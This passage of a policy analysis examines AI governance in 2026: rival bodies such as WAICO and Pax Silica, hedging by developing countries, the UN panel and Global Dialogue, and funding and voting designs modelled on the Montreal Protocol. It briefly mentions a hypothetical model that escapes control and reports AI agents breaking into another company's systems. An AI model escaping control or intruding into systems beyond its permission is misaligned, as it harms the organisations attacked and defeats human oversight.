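The leaders' appeal does not create a bloc, because it has no treaty or headquarters and imposes no duties. It also overlaps with China's position, since China's 2023 initiative supported testing and human control too. If the appeal led to an institution that tested only models from friendly countries, the division between China and the West would deepen. An institution that also tested Chinese models and admitted WAICO members could reduce that division.

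### Are five important countries choosing sides?

The table covers the main groups and declarations for five developing countries. The United States belongs to none of the three groups on the left but signed or joined everything on the right. Of those on the right, China signed only the Bletchley Declaration.

| | WAICO | BRICS | SCO | Bletchley declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | Safety institute network | Pax Silica (spring 2026) |
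|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| India | Apparently not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Not named as a founder | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of these countries appear to be hedging between the United States and China. Four of the five signed the Bletchley declaration, as did both powers, and India and Indonesia are in some groups without the United States and others without China.

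The overlap is much smaller among the three organisations that do continuing work on AI or its supply chain: WAICO, the safety institute network and Pax Silica, the US partnership on minerals and chips. None of the five countries is known to belong to more than one of them. Kenya could be an exception, because it may be among WAICO's ten African founders, which Reuters did not name. *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (León, 2026), an article from Brazil's public news agency, contrasts WAICO with Pax Silica as two visions of AI's future. On that reading, two camps are starting to form, although neither organisation is known to forbid its members from joining the other.

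Outside these organisations, governments still seem to be hedging more than choosing sides. Brazil was a guest at the G7 summit in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. The Brazilian government has said that the country should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western, according to Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026). This report is more convincing because it comes from Chinese state media, which had good reason to present Brazil as a firm partner. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) also describes Brazil's decision to join as a hedge.

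Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, to sign the WAICO agreement. He had led Indonesia's tariff negotiations with the United States the year before. Indonesia reacted mildly to the American chip licence rule in November, and a country that had sided with China would probably have protested more strongly. The rule cannot explain why Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO, because they signed four months before it took effect.

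Pakistan comes closest to having chosen a side. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the agreement himself and praised China's plan at the Security Council. But Pakistan was not at the Bletchley summit, and its companies need US licences for advanced chips, so it may have accepted the only offer it had. Dar still wanted decisions about the pace of AI development to be made at the UN rather than in Shanghai.

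India leans towards the United States on supply chains while keeping its place in BRICS and the SCO. It has a long-running border dispute with China and hopes to lead the Global South, so it would gain little from joining WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Of the five, Kenya is the most directly involved in Western-led testing. It might stay out of WAICO, whatever it thinks of China, because it has too few AI specialists to take part in another organisation.

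Countries can hedge only while both the United States and China tolerate it, and the US official Jacob Helberg has already said that American technology is for trusted partners. If Washington began to treat WAICO membership as a reason to distrust a country, Brazil and Indonesia would have to weigh a few training places against a supply of Nvidia chips. Most of the founders that import such chips would probably reduce their role in WAICO rather than lose them. China could force a similar choice by reserving its best open models for members, though it has shown no sign of doing so.

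### What would a real split look like?

Two organisations with different members can coexist for decades without forming rival blocs. A split into blocs would affect how people build and use AI, most obviously through technical standards. If Brazil required a certificate that only a WAICO laboratory could issue, and the European Union refused to recognise it, a developer would have to meet two sets of requirements or give up one market.

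Rival AI governance blocs have not formed. Chinese and American experts still work on AI standards in the same committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company in Jakarta can download Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama from the same website and run both on one Nvidia server. Engineers can also move models between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, though this takes extra work because the chips use different software. WAICO says it aims to harmonise standards. It could keep systems compatible by adopting ISO's work, or start a division by writing competing standards.

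Testing is already more divided. The network of safety institutes does not include China, and none of the named WAICO founders belongs to it. China has its own group of research and testing bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025. Chinese testers might one day judge a model safe and British testers judge it dangerous, leaving a ministry in Hanoi with no agreed way to compare their reports. The division is not yet complete, because Chinese testers can use the methods in the network's published guidance. A clearer sign of a split would be a government refusing to consider test results because of where they came from.

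A refusal to share reports of serious incidents would be more dangerous, since a model that escaped control or helped someone attack a power grid could threaten both blocs. The United States and China plan to set up an alert channel, which suggests that they have not reached that point. But Brazil could belong to WAICO and Kenya to the safety institute network, and both might still learn of a dangerous model later than the United States and China.

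## What terms could keep developing countries in a lasting arrangement?

Every UN member can already attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on the same terms as the United States and China. The General Assembly created this forum in August 2025 when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also set up a scientific panel on AI. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can bind a government or a company.

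### The UN's scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats between them, despite their countries' dominance in AI computing. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

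António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre. The United States voted against. Its delegate said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, Inquirer Plus reported. But the panel has hardly any authority. It summarises existing research once a year and may not prescribe policy in its reports.

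The panel presented its preliminary report in July. Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs deliberately left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The report did support one of the developing countries' arguments, that the AI divide depends on who can influence the technology as well as who can use it.

### The Geneva meeting

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that only the United States pushed back when the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

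The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and international cooperation. Almost any government could accept these. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also acknowledged differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. These disagreements cover most of what an agreement would have to settle.

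In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars who read the statements governments made in Geneva conclude that access to AI was the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. Human rights divided the delegations. Uruguay's own statement mentioned them, but the statement a Uruguayan delivered for the G77 and China did not.

The UN gave the panel and the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, and the UN must publish them. These contributions include travel support for people from developing countries, so an AI company could pay for a Malawian delegate's flight.

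### The review of the Global Digital Compact

The next Dialogue is on May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. At the review, due in September 2027, the General Assembly may also decide whether either continues.

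Schoemaker (2026) warns in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that a procedural decision could settle much of this in advance. The president of the General Assembly appoints diplomats to lead talks on how the Compact's review will work. If they give it a narrow scope, it will only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. A wide review could also assess bodies such as Pax Silica (the US supply-chain partnership) and WAICO (the China-led AI organisation). Both choose their own members, so outsiders have no standing in them.

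Schoemaker works for the UN's university and has an interest in a bigger role for the UN. A wide review could not change a US chip rule either, but it would oblige the founders of both groups to hear in public what other countries thought of them. Schoemaker also wants money for delegations that lack the experts to follow technical talks, and peer reviews in which governments assess one another, as they already do on human rights.

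### What the main proposals offer

Three sets of proposals go further than the present UN bodies. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a Norwegian-funded New York University brief by Camelli and de Mooij (2026), proposes that governments negotiate a "roadmap" with six annexes. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favors linking existing initiatives through smaller coalitions. Velasco, Martinet and their co-authors propose reforming the AI summits by putting frontier AI in a core track. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund.

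| What countries would get | Proposed by | Who would pay | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests for frontier models | Camelli and de Mooij | Not settled; developers would have to supply information | Shared risk categories and disclosure rules |
| Compatible rules and incident reports | Chatham House | Mostly each country's regulators | Common terms and documents |
| Shared compute | Both of the above | Voluntary donors or coalition members | Pooling equipment and expertise |
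| Money for skills, data and compute | Guterres | Voluntary donors | A national AI strategy and international cooperation |
| A vote on the frontier AI agenda | Velasco and colleagues | Probably hosts and core members | Entry criteria that the core group reviews |

Giving developing countries a vote costs little money, but the countries that now decide would lose some control. Under the summit plan, hosting would rotate among regions where possible, and periodic reviews of the entry criteria would give Kenya or Brazil a way into the core group. Existing members could also use the reviews to tighten the criteria when a candidate was close to meeting them, unless they published the criteria in advance and agreed not to tighten them for countries already preparing to join.

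Common tests would be more useful to a country deciding whether its hospitals should use a model. In Geneva, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the UN panel define testing protocols and recommend benchmarks. But the panel's mandate covers only the analysis of existing research, so the General Assembly would have to widen it. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so the roadmap would also need another venue where governments could negotiate the text.

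Chatham House's plan is less demanding and could start sooner. It adopts a Costa Rican suggestion for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which means shared terminology, comparable risk categories, similar documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A developer in Nairobi could then prepare one set of evidence for several regulators. Kazakhstan could also use the plan, since it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Chatham House accepts that the plan could not constrain the United States or China.

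None of these plans covers early warning in any detail, though it may be the cheapest thing the leading countries could offer. In September, the UN panel published a brief about the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems in July. The brief was useful to governments with no other source of technical advice, but a power company that needs to protect itself can't wait two months. A developer could instead tell national emergency teams that a model with a new hacking ability was coming and which kinds of systems to update first. In return, the teams would keep the warning secret and report incidents in their own countries.

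### Compute, models and money

Compute coalitions already exist on a small scale. Chatham House cites Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. But a coalition of poor countries would have little compute to pool, so a richer member such as Brazil would have to provide most of it and would probably decide who used it.

Many buyers might value a promise of continued service more than extra chips. After the US order that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June, many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Washington could promise 90 days' notice before cutting off hospitals, banks and emergency services, except where it had evidence of an attack. Customers would have to accept monitoring for misuse.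 The promise would cost the US government very little money, though it would give up some freedom to act.

Guterres wants $3 billion for his fund, which would help every country reach a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models. An early UN presentation had asked for $10 billion in start-up money, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. If the 130 or so members of the G77 shared $3 billion equally, each would get

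$3 billion ÷ 130 ≈ $23 million

This sum would buy 770 to 920 H100 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each, leaving nothing for electricity or engineers. It would go further if spent on training and rented compute.

Voluntary funding is the main weakness. Donors can stop paying whenever their priorities change, and Guterres, who has promoted the fund, leaves office at the end of 2026. The World Health Organization's flu framework avoids this problem by charging the companies that use its virus network, and an AI fund could similarly charge chip makers. If Nvidia sold the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 for $40,000 each, a 1% charge would raise about $2.4 billion a year. Many of the chips are cheaper, so the real sum would be lower. The United States would have to permit the charge, which seems unlikely while it rejects global governance of AI.

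Development banks are a more realistic source of funding for now. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in February and were still moving it "from launch to delivery" in October, according to UNDP (2026). Development-bank money can pay for data centres and training, but it gives recipients no influence over frontier models.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

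In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Rich countries had released most of these gases. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out because they thought the terms were unfair. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments improved the terms at a meeting in London.

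The Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its obligations by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person a year. Rich countries largely stopped producing CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

Rich countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries controls the money. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

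The treaty also barred members from trading the controlled substances with non-members. This made staying out costly and discouraged factories from moving to countries without limits. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the treaty's requirements. Indonesia has no comparable way out of US chip controls, because no treaty or fixed set of conditions would end its licence requirement.

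The amended Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer places obligations on richer countries as well as developing ones. It recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on finance and technology from richer ones. If a developing country cannot comply because this help has not arrived, it can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Every UN member has ratified the protocol.

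### Why AI is a harder case

Scientists can measure the air to check whether countries are complying with the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. An illegal AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use and access to data centres, and someone could copy a finished model onto a few disks.

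Frontier developers would also have to open their laboratories to inspection. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points out that neither the United States nor China seems willing, but that international nuclear inspection also looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. That precedent is a fair reason to keep trying, but the agency's inspectors mostly went to other countries and never policed the American and Soviet weapons laboratories. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect Malaysia more closely than California, confirming many developing countries' suspicion that the rules would bind them more tightly than the leading AI powers.

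Frontier AI is also far more valuable than CFCs were. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs that still kept food cold. A frontier model has no such substitute, because the same ability often makes it both useful and dangerous, as with Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Cheating on CFCs gained a country only cheaper refrigerators, but a country that broke an AI agreement while others held back could gain a military or commercial lead.

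This also makes compensation difficult. Nobody can say how much India would lose by not training a frontier model in 2030, whereas engineers can estimate the cost of refitting a factory in Pune.

A long delay for developing countries would be dangerous for some AI rules. A refrigerator factory that changed its gas late did a limited amount of extra damage, but a single model that helped someone start a pandemic could do most of the harm the agreement was meant to prevent. Training costs are falling as well. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell sixfold a year, as Ho and Denain's team estimated, a three-year delay would reduce it by a factor of

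6<sup>3</sup> = 216

Developing countries could have extra time to pay fees, set up a regulator and file detailed reports. A country with fewer than 5,000 H100 chips in total could go without routine inspections, since 5,000 would currently take about 19 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But rules against models that help make biological weapons would have to apply everywhere from the start.

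Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. An AI agreement that covered frontier testing, jobs, children, energy and elections would offer something to every government but would be much harder to enforce. Negotiators could keep the binding rules narrow and let the fund cover a wider range of issues.

### Leaks, delays and token seats

Sharing access to powerful models would increase the risk of leaks. Suppose that 200 organisations have access to a restricted model and that each has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

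1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 63%

If 130 emergency teams from developing countries joined on the same assumptions, the risk would rise to about 81%. The objection is therefore serious, but most of the risk comes from the organisations that already have access. The kind of access also matters, because a developer can cancel a stolen password for a model on its own servers but cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. New members could use the model on the developer's servers, under supervision, and governments with a record of hacking their opponents could get warnings and software fixes instead of access.

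Giving every country a vote could delay urgent decisions. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation acknowledges that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. But a universal body can let a few people handle emergencies. The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency on expert advice, without a vote by its more than 190 member governments. The temporary recommendations that follow expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. An AI body could let a small group order an immediate pause in a model's release, with the same kind of time limit. The health recommendations are not binding, though, and a pause would achieve much less if companies could ignore it.

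A token seat could cause more resentment than no seat, because a minister who sits in meetings for five years without changing a sentence loses the hope that joining would help. This is plausible, but the survey experiments on international organisations tested the effect of an equal say, not a token seat. The best response is to give new members control of something. Developing countries on the Montreal fund's committee can block a project they dislike. Kenya's institute could similarly lead the testing of models in African languages, with a budget and the right to publish its results.

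### Different voters for security and benefits

An agreement could also let different groups of countries vote on security and on benefits. If an agreement had 100 members and 15 of them hosted frontier developers or very large data centres, a simple two-thirds rule would let the other 85 impose a limit on training without the support of any host, and the hosts would probably ignore it. If the 15 decided everything, the 85 would be in much the same position as today.

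| Decision | Who would vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause on a model | The 15 hosts | 8, for three months at most |
| Spending, training places and access | A council with equal numbers from both groups | A majority of each half |
| Long-term limits on training | All 100 | 67, including 8 hosts and 43 others |

Malaysia and Brazil could qualify for the security group as hosts of data centres, so the group would not consist only of rich countries and China. Decisions on the long-term limits need to involve both groups because the limits affect both safety and development.

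The United States would almost certainly refuse to let eight other hosts outvote it on security, and China might refuse too. Negotiators could give both countries a veto over pauses and training limits. Pakistan would then have good reason to call the arrangement a new form of gatekeeping, but it would still gain a real vote on the money and the training places.

Donors could defeat the scheme by withholding their money whenever the council displeased them. One possible remedy is to link compliance to help, as the Montreal Protocol does. Malaysia, for example, could agree to admit inspectors to its data centres on the condition that they leave if the fund stopped paying what it had promised or Malaysian engineers stopped taking part in the testing.
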